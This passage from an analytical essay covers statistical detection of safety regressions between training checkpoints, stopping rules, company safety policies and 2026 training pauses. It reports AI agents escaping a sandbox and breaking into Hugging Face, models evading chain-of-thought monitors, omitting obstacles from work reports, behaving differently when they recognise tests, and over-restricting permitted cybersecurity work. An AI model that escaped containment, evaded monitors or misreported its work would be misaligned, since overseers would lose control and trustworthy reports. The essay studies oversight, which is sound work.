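which comes to about 3,100. (The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 0.84 corresponds to 80% power.) A developer that only wants to detect declines can use a one-sided test, with a cut-off of 1.645, and needs about 2,500 runs. The original result falls just short of that cut-off too.

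The rarer the violation, the more runs it takes to detect a doubling.

| Earlier violation rate | Later violation rate | Runs per checkpoint for 80% power (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

This is a good reason to use difficult prompts, which produce more violations. But if the violation rate doubles on difficult prompts, it may not have doubled in ordinary use.

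A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that safety has stayed the same. If it counted as proof, a developer could pass every comparison by running very small tests. One way to prevent this is to require the developer to show that any increase is smaller than a set margin, which statisticians call a *non-inferiority test*. Small samples make this test harder to pass. With a margin of one percentage point, the result of 12 and 21 fails, because the increase could be as large as two points. If the true rate had stayed at 1.2%, about 1,500 runs per checkpoint would give an 80% chance of passing a one-sided version of the test.

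A checkpoint can produce zero violations in testing and still have a true violation rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 1,000 runs without a violation show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such runs.

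Two checkpoints in a row with no observed violations can therefore hide a large increase in the violation rate. If the rate has risen from 0.01% to 0.2%, the later checkpoint still has a 13.5% chance of no violations in 1,000 runs. If the earlier checkpoint has no violations and the later one has five, chance is a less likely explanation. With equal numbers of runs and no real change, each violation would be equally likely to come from either checkpoint, so all five would come from the later one about 3% of the time (½⁵).

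The 3/n limit applies only to situations like those in the test. OpenAI made a similar point on 9 September 2026, when it updated the card for GPT-6 Astra to say that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. If a checkpoint breaks into a real company's network even once, that is enough to show it can, without a significance test.

### Pairs and clusters

A developer can often learn more from the same number of runs by giving both checkpoints the same prompts. Some prompts cause violations much more often than others, and comparing the results prompt by prompt removes much of that variation. The developer then looks only at the prompts on which the checkpoints differed.

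The two cases below use the same totals of 12 and 21 violations, from 1,000 prompts with one run each. The checkpoints usually fail on the same prompts in the first case and on different prompts in the second.

| | Both checkpoints fail | Only the earlier fails | Only the later fails | Chance of a split at least this uneven, in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same prompts | 10 | 2 | 11 | About 1% |
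| Mostly different prompts | 2 | 10 | 19 | About 7% |

If the checkpoints were equally safe, the prompts on which they differed would split evenly between them, on average. A split of 11 to 2 is fairly strong evidence of a decline, while 19 to 10 is much weaker. If a report gives only the totals, readers can't tell these cases apart.

Repeating the same tasks adds less information than the number of runs suggests. If a developer runs 100 scenarios ten times each, the ten runs of one scenario will often have similar results. With m runs per scenario and a correlation ρ between them, the sample is worth approximately

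effective number of runs = total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. The z value would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8, and the difference would no longer look suggestive. If writing new scenarios is practical, running 1,000 scenarios once each is usually better than running 100 ten times. Runs can also affect each other directly, as in AISI's July incident, when later agents followed instructions that an earlier one had left online.

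A simple way to deal with both pairing and clustering is to calculate each checkpoint's violation rate on each scenario, then subtract the earlier rate from the later one. The average of these differences is the estimated change. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of scenarios, so extra runs of a scenario reduce the standard error only as far as they make the estimate more precise.

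Even a well-supported difference between two checkpoints may not last, because a model's behaviour can fluctuate from one training step to the next. Testing the next few checkpoints would show whether the difference persists.

### Many measures and repeated looks

A developer will usually track many behaviours. One that applies 20 safety measures to each of 10 checkpoints makes 200 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a decline, the developer should expect about 10 false alarms even if nothing has got worse. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at each checkpoint is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer that fully investigated every alarm would soon be tempted to ignore them.

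One correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, so that each must meet a level of 0.025%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the training run to at most about 5%. However, the cut-off for z rises from 1.645 to about 3.5, and the runs needed per checkpoint in the earlier example rise from about 2,500 to 7,500. Without the extra runs, the developer would miss more real declines.

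Confirming each alarm with new runs is usually a more efficient way to reduce false alarms. If both rounds use the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms falls from 10 to 0.5, and only the measures that raised an alarm need a second test. The second test should be larger, because if each round catches 80% of real declines, the two together catch only about 64%. It also shouldn't reuse the runs that raised the alarm, because those are the most likely to have scored badly by chance.

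A developer can also reduce false alarms by choosing a few main measures in advance. With three measures instead of 20, the expected number of false alarms over ten checkpoints is 1.5. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers sometimes record their test procedures, scoring criteria and statistical plans beforehand, which makes it harder to search the results for a convenient answer. It also warns that this can be undesirable, because testers often discover faults in an evaluation only when they run it. A good compromise is to let testers change the plan as long as they record the change and the reason for it.

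Looking at results before a test has finished causes more false alarms. A tester might plan 5,000 runs, check after every 1,000 and stop as soon as z passes 1.96 in either direction. With five looks, the false alarm rate is about 14% instead of 5%. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 at every look brings it back to 5%. The tester can also start with a much stricter cut-off, about 4.56, and relax it to 2.04 by the fifth look. This leaves more power for the final look, but only a very large decline would end the test early.

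### Gradual drift

A rule that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a slow decline in safety. If the rule allows the violation rate to rise by one percentage point at each checkpoint, the rate can rise by ten points over ten checkpoints. The developer also needs to compare every checkpoint with a fixed baseline, such as the last version that passed a full review.

Comparing with a fixed baseline also takes far fewer runs. If a violation rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.3 percentage points at each checkpoint, detecting the first increase with 80% power would take about 20,000 runs per checkpoint. After ten increases the rate would be 4%, and about 420 runs per checkpoint would be enough to distinguish it from the baseline, but safety would have been declining for ten checkpoints by then.

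A *cumulative sum* can detect the drift sooner. At each checkpoint, the developer takes the increase over the baseline, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + current rate − baseline rate − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.25 points, the total in this example would be 0.05, 0.40, 1.05 and 2.00 at the four checkpoints. An alarm set at 1.5 would go off at the fourth, when the violation rate was 2.2%. A rule that allowed a rise of one point per step would never trigger an alarm. Real measurements are noisier, so the developer should simulate many runs with no decline and choose an alarm level that rarely goes off in them.

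The baseline needs a larger sample than the later checkpoints, because any error in it affects every comparison. If the baseline scored unusually well by chance, every later checkpoint would look worse by comparison. In the example with rates of 1.2% and 2.1%, testing the baseline 10,000 times would also reduce the runs needed for each later checkpoint from about 3,100 to about 2,250.

If a developer uses the best-scoring checkpoint as the baseline, its score is probably partly luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 1.5% and the developer tests each one 1,000 times, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 0.9% on average. The next checkpoint will probably look less safe even if it is just as safe. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen checkpoint again and using only the new result as the baseline.

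Keeping a baseline for a long time also has drawbacks. The tests may become too easy, and developers may end up training on similar material. In its September update, OpenAI identified which of Astra's alignment tests it had built after training, so readers know the model couldn't have trained on those exact tests. A developer should add new tests for the same reason, and relate their results to those of the old tests.

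### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2

OpenAI already checks for regressions between releases. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says it uses one set of tests for deceptive behaviour mainly for this purpose. The more recent *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published by OpenAI on 17 November 2026, compares GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6 Astra.

According to the summary that thezvi quotes, both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agents at work. But OpenAI observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. OpenAI had described Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6.2 could be less robust than Astra and still more robust than Sol. A comparison with a fixed older baseline, such as Sol, would show whether GPT-6.2 had lost all of Astra's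 improvement or only part of it.

Moving a model's refusal boundary may not make it more resistant to jailbreaks. The boundary determines which requests the model should refuse, while jailbreak resistance is how reliably it refuses them when someone tries to trick it. If a model starts refusing more kinds of request, fewer attacks may succeed even though the same tricks still work on other requests. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated, which seems fair.

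To evaluate the repair, OpenAI would need to repeat the original jailbreak test, try new attacks against the adjusted models and measure how many harmless requests they refuse. There is some evidence that stricter limits make models less useful for permitted work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on higher-risk cybersecurity requests, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. The report attributes the tighter restrictions to the models' hacking abilities, so the loss of usefulness may not come from the jailbreak repair.

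Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might say that a task was complete without mentioning that it couldn't run one of the checks. An average over all the alignment tests could easily have hidden this, because most of the results had barely changed. The decline is less likely to be a sampling fluke because it appeared in both models. It could have a single cause, such as a change in training that affected both. Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating.

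The rise in evaluation awareness from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra makes the other comparisons harder to interpret. Suppose two checkpoints each break the rules in 1% of runs when they recognise a test and 3% when they don't. If the earlier one recognises 10% of tests and the later one recognises 40%, their overall violation rates are 2.8% and 2.2%. The later checkpoint looks safer even though it behaves the same as the earlier one in both situations.

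A tester can look for this by reporting results separately for runs with and without remarks about being tested. That helps only if the model mentions that it may be in a test, and Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without saying so. Runs with such remarks may also differ in other ways, such as being less realistic, so a difference in results doesn't prove that awareness caused it.

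Mowshowitz goes further. He thinks similar scores from one model to the next mean that developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to grow. This is plausible if newer models behave better whenever they recognise a test. But OpenAI's comparison of tests with production found the reverse for warnings, so greater awareness could also make a newer model look worse than it is. The similar scores are weak evidence that alignment stayed the same, and they don't establish that it declined.

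According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra is also better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, so comparisons based on monitor flags could miss a decline in safety. If the monitor's detection rate fell from 80% to 60% while misbehaviour rose by a third, the number of flags wouldn't change. Before relying on such a comparison, a developer should test the monitor on known misbehaviour by both models.

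All these results compare releases, not neighbouring checkpoints. OpenAI published the two cards 75 days apart, and the models may differ in their data, training tasks, refusal training and much else. The results show that jailbreak resistance fell between the two models, but not which stage of training reduced it or whether the fall was sudden.

If the developer has saved checkpoints from the training run, it can search for the cause afterwards. It tests the middle checkpoint, keeps whichever half contains the change and repeats. With 64 intervals between saved checkpoints, this takes six rounds, though each round may need thousands of test runs. The method works best for a single lasting change. A gradual decline doesn't happen at a single step, and if the model got worse and then recovered, the search could continue in the wrong half.

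## Writing a rule that stops training

A developer that finds a decline still has to decide whether to stop. By then it has a release date and a team that has spent months on the training run, so people can easily talk themselves into continuing. A *stopping rule* specifies in advance which result halts training, who halts it and what permits a restart.

### Four kinds of trigger

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, training might stop if the helpful-only version of a checkpoint can break into a defended hospital network without human help. This trigger can stop training before anyone gets hurt, even if the released version would refuse every such request. It misses changes in behaviour, so a checkpoint that is no better at hacking but has started to ignore its instructions would pass. It also works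 only once, because after one checkpoint crosses the threshold, later ones will normally be above it too, and the trigger can't show which of them is worse.

An *absolute violation rate* is a fixed ceiling, such as unauthorised actions in at most 2% of test runs. Slow upward drift will eventually reach it, but a checkpoint could go from 0.1% to 1.9%, a nineteenfold increase, without doing so. The figure also means little unless the test is specified. OpenAI got 0% and AISI got 29.2% when they tested in different ways whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems it had no permission to attack, so a developer that can choose the test has a lot of control over the result.

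A trigger based on a *safety regression* compares each checkpoint with an earlier one, and would catch the rise from 0.1% to 1.9%. It misses a model that was bad from the start. If the earlier checkpoint breaks the rules in 10% of runs, a new one that does the same will pass. It can also miss a growing danger when the rate stays level, because unauthorised actions in 1% of runs are much more serious if the model has become an expert hacker.

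The remaining trigger is a *single grave event*, such as an agent reaching a real computer outside its sandbox. It needs no statistics, and it can catch failures too rare to appear in a test of a few thousand runs. But it works only if somebody notices the event, and only after the event has happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants developers to treat an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. That seems right, because otherwise a good sandbox would hide how often the model tries to leave. But stopping a run for every blocked attempt might leave little time for training, so a developer could pause for an escape and count blocked attempts towards the violation rate.

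### Which measurement should feed which decision

Developers should decide whether to keep building on a set of weights by testing the model alone, using the helpful-only version to measure capabilities. Anything that training has put into a checkpoint can carry over to later checkpoints and to every product made from them. To decide whether the current run may continue for now, developers should test its containment, meaning the sandbox, network isolation and monitoring around it. They should use full-system scores to decide whether to release a product.

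Deciding only whether to release a model leaves much of the risk unaddressed. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, points out that a developer's own staff can misuse a model, a misaligned model can do harm in internal use, and thieves can steal stored weights. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

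A sandbox that held last month's checkpoint may not hold a new one that is better at hacking, so the useful test is to have the new checkpoint attack it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommended in September 2026 guidance that developers repeatedly attack their sandboxes and research infrastructure with checkpoints from frontier runs, after analysing whether the exercise itself is safe.

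If containment is good enough, the model on its own may not need to be safe, just as a biologist can work with a dangerous virus in a laboratory that contains it. Developers already make helpful-only models on purpose and keep them in closed environments, so it would be strange to forbid training whenever a checkpoint would be dangerous outside one.

The trouble is how good the containment would have to be. Roughly,

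expected escapes = task runs × share with an escape attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a training run includes a million tasks, the model tries to escape its sandbox in 0.1% of them, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The expected number of escapes is 0.1. If the attempt rate rises to 1%, the expected number rises to 1, even though the sandbox is the same. Better hacking skills would also increase the success rate. A success rate that low is hard to confirm by testing, especially since a gap that one agent finds may work for all the others.

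In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it can't rely on sandboxes alone to constrain highly capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

A developer can reasonably continue training a model that would be unsafe outside its containment, provided that it has tested the containment against that model. If the model becomes less safe, that is still a reason to pause and investigate, even if the containment has not weakened. The change reduces one factor in the system's safety and suggests that training is rewarding the wrong thing, so more of the same training may make the problem worse.

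### One rule in full

The following rule is an invented example for a reinforcement learning run that trains a coding agent. A real developer would have to adjust the numbers to its own test.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The checkpoint with its trained refusals, the run's own instructions and tools, and a fixed amount of thinking. No outside safeguard blocks its actions, but all of them take place in a sealed simulation |
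| Measure | The share of runs in which the agent completes an action that it had no authority to take |
| Schedule | Every 500 training steps, and at the end of the run |
| Baseline | The last checkpoint that passed a full review. Testers run it again alongside each new checkpoint |
| Margin | An increase of 1 percentage point |
| Sample | 2,000 scenarios, with one run of each per checkpoint. A second test uses 4,000 new scenarios |
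| Confidence | A 90% confidence interval for the increase, with 5% beyond each end |
| Investigate | If the whole interval is above zero but below 1 point, training continues while staff look for the cause |
| Hold | If the interval includes 1 point, training stops for the second test |
| Pause | Training stops until restart if the whole interval is above 1 point, if the second test fails to put the whole interval below 1 point, or if an agent reaches a real system outside the sandbox |
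| Roll back | If staff trace the decline to something the model learned, they return to the last checkpoint that passed |
| Who decides | The head of evaluation orders a hold or pause. The head of training can appeal, but training stays stopped in the meantime |
| Time limit | A hold that reaches 72 hours becomes a pause |
| Restart | A written explanation of the cause, a fix, a passed 4,000-scenario test and a passed containment test. The head of evaluation and a board member both sign |

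If the whole interval is below 1 point and includes zero, or is below zero, training simply continues.

Suppose the baseline takes unauthorised actions in 20 of 2,000 runs (1.0%) and the new checkpoint does so in 76 (3.8%). The increase is 2.8 points, with an interval from about 2.0 to 3.6. The whole interval is above the margin, so the head of evaluation pauses training that day. Staff might then find that a faulty grader had been rewarding agents for using passwords they found. They would fix the grader and go back to the last checkpoint that passed, since training has already reinforced the habit in the later weights.

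The result is ambiguous if violations rise from 20 to 30. The increase is 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.1, so the new checkpoint may be no worse or may have doubled its violation rate. Training goes on hold for the second test. If violations rise from 41 to 52 in that test, with 4,000 runs each, the upper end of the interval is 0.7 points and training resumes. If they rise from 41 to 70, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.2 points and the hold becomes a pause.

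In that last case, the rule stops the run even though the true increase may well be below the margin. This is deliberate, because an inconclusive second test counts against continuing.

If both checkpoints have a true violation rate of 1%, about one comparison in 15 leads to an unnecessary hold, and well under one in a thousand leads to a pause. If the new checkpoint's rate has doubled to 2%, it passes both tests about 11% of the time. (These figures assume independent scenarios and ignore the pairing, which would usually help.) A rise of half a percentage point passes about four times in five, but the baseline stays fixed, so any further rises will add to the measured difference.

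Whether this is a good balance depends on what each mistake costs. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of a real decline is greater than

cost of an unnecessary stop ÷ (cost of an unnecessary stop + cost of a miss)

Suppose an unnecessary hold delays training by three days, and a missed decline means throwing away 27 days of training later. Stopping breaks even when the probability of a real decline is 3 ÷ (3 + 27), or 10%. Now suppose that one checkpoint in 20 has doubled its violation rate and the others haven't changed. Out of 1,000 checkpoints, the first test would stop about 47 of the 50 bad ones and 62 of the 950 good ones. About 43% of stops would therefore follow a real decline. That is far above the break-even point, so stopping would be worthwhile even though most stops would be false alarms.

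An agent that escapes might harm someone outside the company, and days of lost training are a poor measure of that harm. This rule therefore pauses training immediately after the first escape.

### What published policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an explicit instruction to halt development. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. At the High threshold, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model and suitable security while developing it. At the Critical threshold, it needs safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it is supposed to "halt further development".

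OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it has considerable control over when a halt ends. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Decoder noted that OpenAI could also get out of a halt by adjusting its requirements, which it may do if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

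Most of the thresholds are qualitative. For example, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, so someone has to judge how many systems count as "many". One of the Critical thresholds for self-improvement is numerical, and a model meets it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. A developer that waited for it would have trained through most of the acceleration before having to stop.

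The Critical clause concerns ability, so it wouldn't require a halt if a checkpoint became twice as likely to ignore its instructions but no more capable. OpenAI does ask for a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has High or Critical abilities and can also act for long periods without direction, but this is weaker than requiring a halt.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU, bases decisions on *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards. If this is acceptable with a suitable margin, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use. The company sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a new tier of risk, but the final decision "reflects a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out,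 which puts the burden of proof where the invented rule does.

The two documents also differ on how severe a harm must be to count. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment is broader than a capability threshold because a change in the model's behaviour could also make the risks unacceptable. However, each company defines its own risk tiers and safety margins, so it decides how large that change must be.

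METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine company policies with capability thresholds, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR says that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its 2025 framework listed putting development on hold as a possible but not automatic response when mitigations were insufficient.

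All three policies covered in an earlier edition of METR's comparison included conditions for halting development. Anthropic has since loosened its own conditions. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

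### OpenAI's rules for training runs

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework, and described a trigger based on a single event. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

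This default is well designed because confusion leads to a stop instead of more training. But it is slow for an automated agent. OpenAI aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning, so an hour could pass before anyone had to act. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to Mowshowitz's outline, the guidance includes approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, a record of dissenting views, and the ability to pause a run and roll it back. He would like the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto as well, so that the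 decision doesn't rest with one level of management. The guidance covers only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

The Indian Express reports an unusual recommendation that developers track whether models recognise tests and set "specific blocking thresholds", though it gives no value for them. A developer would stop training because it can no longer trust its measurements, whether or not the model has done anything wrong.

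Such a threshold is risky if the developer measures recognition by counting the model's remarks. Training that made the model mention its suspicions less often would lower the count without making the model less aware. OpenAI's guidance partly addresses this by also recommending that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for leaving out such remarks, but the model may still learn indirectly to omit them.

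OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. During internal deployment, staff can give the model access to the wider internet, the company's code and Slack, so alignment and live monitoring become more important. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by large numbers of people. These stages fit the earlier division between containment, the model alone and the full system fairly well.

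The stop mechanism has become faster too. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes OpenAI's Control Room, a central system in which each research task has an identity number. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. Before producing an answer, the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room, and the request fails if someone has stopped the task. Permissions are cached briefly, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models get no permission until it recovers.

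According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the November post, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI now has a nearly complete rule for this kind of event, with a trigger, an action and a time limit.

The 30 minutes and the 35 seconds limit how long a reaction may take. How much deception or unauthorised action is too much remains a matter of judgement in the published accounts, and none includes a margin like the one percentage point in the invented rule.

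### Ways around a rule

A margin would give developers a target, so they might train towards the test. The simplest protection is to test on scenarios that the training team can't see, and to add new ones regularly. Training on realistic failures can be legitimate, though. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model that improved on tests built from real incidents also behaved more safely in production. After such training, the developer needs new scenarios to confirm the improvement.

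Redefining the baseline is easier to prevent. In the invented rule, only a checkpoint that has passed a full review can become the baseline, so the training team can't quietly switch to a worse one after a week of poor results.

A developer could also save fewer checkpoints, because each one is another chance to fail. Tying the schedule to training steps makes this harder, but the developer could still space checkpoints further apart in the next version of the rule. Because of this incentive, Anna Wang's proposal in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) leaves training unrestricted and delays internal use instead.

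Under her rule, the developer files a *hash* of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. For the next X days, the company may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. X starts at 10 and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents, take longer to find. The rule applies to a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model that completed the wait. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

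Wang's second reason for not delaying training is that a delay creates an *algorithmic overhang*. Researchers would keep finding better methods while training was on hold, so abilities might jump when it resumed. Delaying internal use instead avoids this and gives testers a fixed period that nobody can shorten to meet a deadline.

But the proposal leaves a large gap, because safety testing and training are the only two activities Wang allows before the wait is over. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a model got limited access to the internet during training in September. Her rule could have been in force both times without preventing either incident. A developer would still need a rule for events during training, and some check on whether the model is getting worse.

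Anthropic has adopted a narrower wait. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on more capable successors. Safety and security work can go ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers.

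Waits like these may delay AI progress less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used an existing model of AI progress to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on a very speculative forecast. If the general result is right, waiting periods are a weak way to slow AI down, but they allow time for testing with fairly little delay.

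### Pausing alone

A developer that pauses training under its rule while its rivals have no such rule may lose customers, staff and influence over what happens next. If the rivals are also less careful, the pause could make the world less safe. Anthropic's retreat from its old pledge shows that this worry affects policies.

OpenAI has made the same argument for shared limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan in which developers would show that their safeguards are adequate at successive thresholds of ability. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how to pass it.

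*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), an older proposal from the research organisation GovAI, covers more of the procedure in five steps. First, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Second, if a model fails, its developer pauses certain kinds of research. Third, that developer tells the other developers, who pause related work as well. Fourth, the developers study the abilities and put precautions in place. Fifth, they resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Developers could coordinate voluntarily under public pressure, through an agreement, through a shared auditor or under a law.

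Coordination removes much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but it also means that a false alarm stops more training. If a three-day hold at one company also stopped four others, the five companies would lose 15 days of training between them, and the break-even probability in the earlier example would rise from 10% to about 36%. A sensible scheme would let each developer hold its own run on weak evidence and stop the others only after a confirmed pause. The trigger for stopping the others would also have to concern something the companies have in common, so an ability they are all about to reach might qualify, but a faulty grader at one company would not.

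Competitors who agree to restrict their work may break antitrust law. Mowshowitz argues that this problem disappears if companies act together in response to a law or a lawsuit. Amodei wants a law partly because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let a qualified agency block the training or deployment of models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. This would tie a capability threshold to evidence about safety, which most company policies do only loosely. Amodei doesn't propose values for the thresholds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes critics who think the plan is far too weak, including Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

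A national law would leave foreign competitors free to continue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If the Americans slowed down, the Chinese would have less to copy, so limits on American training would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that any slowdown hands the lead to China, but it doesn't help an American company whose closest rival is also American. The better reply to that company is that a hold under the invented rule lasts at most three days, and a missed decline might set it back by weeks.

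### Safety cases and numerical thresholds

OpenAI's September guidance depends on safety cases, which test safety with a structured argument rather than a numerical margin. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies safety cases to development, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI wants to use them to decide whether a training run may continue.

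For the coding agent, the main claim might be that two more weeks of training will not harm anyone outside the company. The case would break this into smaller claims: the agent rarely tries to leave its sandbox, the sandbox stops nearly all attempts, the monitors detect the rest, and staff can stop the run within a minute. Each claim needs its own evidence. Reviewers then ask what would make each claim false, and whether one fault could make several false at once.

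A numerical threshold covers only one measurement, so a run could stay below it even if somebody accidentally opened the sandbox to the internet. A safety case can cover both the violation rate and the sandbox's security, and can justify accepting a higher violation rate in a closed simulation than in an agent that reads the company's email.

But a skilled team under deadline pressure can probably write a persuasive safety case for almost anything. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases. Ideally, it would want a case to end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it thinks a mathematical guarantee is probably unachievable. Mowshowitz worries about any approach that lists known risks and answers them one by one, because a very capable model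 may do something that isn't on the list.

Developers can also game numerical limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits on training based partly on perplexity. Developers would agree not to build models that predict text better than a certain level until they could monitor them well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply that a developer could probably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to any word containing a Z, so it would have very poor perplexity on ordinary text and stay within the limit. They still think a concrete metric is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case.

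A developer can make the numerical threshold a condition of the safety argument. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI already records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. For a training run, one of those conditions could be a rise of more than one percentage point in the rate of unauthorised actions. If a checkpoint exceeded that limit, the approval would lapse and training would stop without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous. Before restarting, the team would have to write a new safety case explaining the rise.

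## How the training pauses of 2026 were decided

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some training in 2026, so there is now a small record of how developers make this decision. The useful facts about each case are what triggered the decision, whether the evidence was about the model or the system around it, what stopped, for how long, and what allowed it to restart.

### The Hugging Face incident and the first pause

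In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their usual safeguards off. The models got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. This happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI trains its models on similar infrastructure.

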